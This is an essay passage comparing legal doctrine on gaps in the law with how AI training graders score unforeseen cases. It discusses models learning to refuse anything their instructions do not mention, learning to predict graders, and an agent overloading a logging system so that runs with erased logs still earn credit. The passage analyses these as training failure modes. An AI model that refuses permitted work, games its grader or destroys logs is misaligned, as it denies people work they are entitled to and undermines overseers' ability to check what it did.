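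Many lawyers think that courts should never declare a non liquet. The jurist Lauterpacht discusses a 1953 draft convention that would have barred arbitration tribunals from declaring one on the ground that the law was silent or obscure, and observes that international tribunals had consistently rejected the practice anyway. Quane writes that a court can instead hold that whatever the law doesn't prohibit is permitted, that the legal system is complete and therefore contains an answer, or that the case is special. Permitting whatever isn't prohibited is close to grading by the letter of a rubric, one of the five responses to an unforeseen case.

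### Where the comparison with law fails

Courts are reluctant to leave a dispute undecided because the people in it need an answer. A grader is freer to leave a training run undecided, since nobody is waiting for the verdict on one run out of millions. If the developer leaves out gift refunds for a month, it loses some data, and the model's behavior with gifts mostly stays the same.

The unfairness of unwritten rules also matters less when grading a model. The principle of "no penalty without law" protects people, who plan their lives around the rules and can't obey a rule that doesn't exist yet. A model in training has no comparable claim to advance notice. But unlike a fine, which leaves a person free to think the rule was wrong, a low score changes the model itself. If graders give low scores for gift refunds under a rule that nobody wrote, the model may learn to refuse those refunds,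 or to refuse anything its instructions don't mention.

If graders use their own judgment to fill gaps in a specification, the model may also learn to predict the graders. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes the same effect among traders, who do better on a vague question by studying the person who will settle it than by studying the event. The refund agent would learn what its grader thinks about gifts, which may differ from what the company wants. Developers therefore have good reason not to penalize a model for breaking unwritten rules, even if the penalty would not be unfair to the model.

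Intent matters less in training than in court. The federal rule reserves its harshest measures for parties that meant to destroy evidence, partly because it would be unjust to punish someone so severely for an accident. But if an agent overloads the logging system and runs with erased logs get half a mark, training will reinforce the habit whenever the agent would otherwise have failed, whether or not it meant to erase anything. The developer should therefore ask only whether working differently would have preserved the evidence.

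When a developer uses the scores to compare models, people again have something at stake. A company whose model falls in a ranking because of an unstated requirement can fairly object that it had no notice of the rule. Doubt about a rule should count against whoever wrote the test here. Leaving the task out also doesn't teach the model to look for loopholes, because nobody is training on the result.
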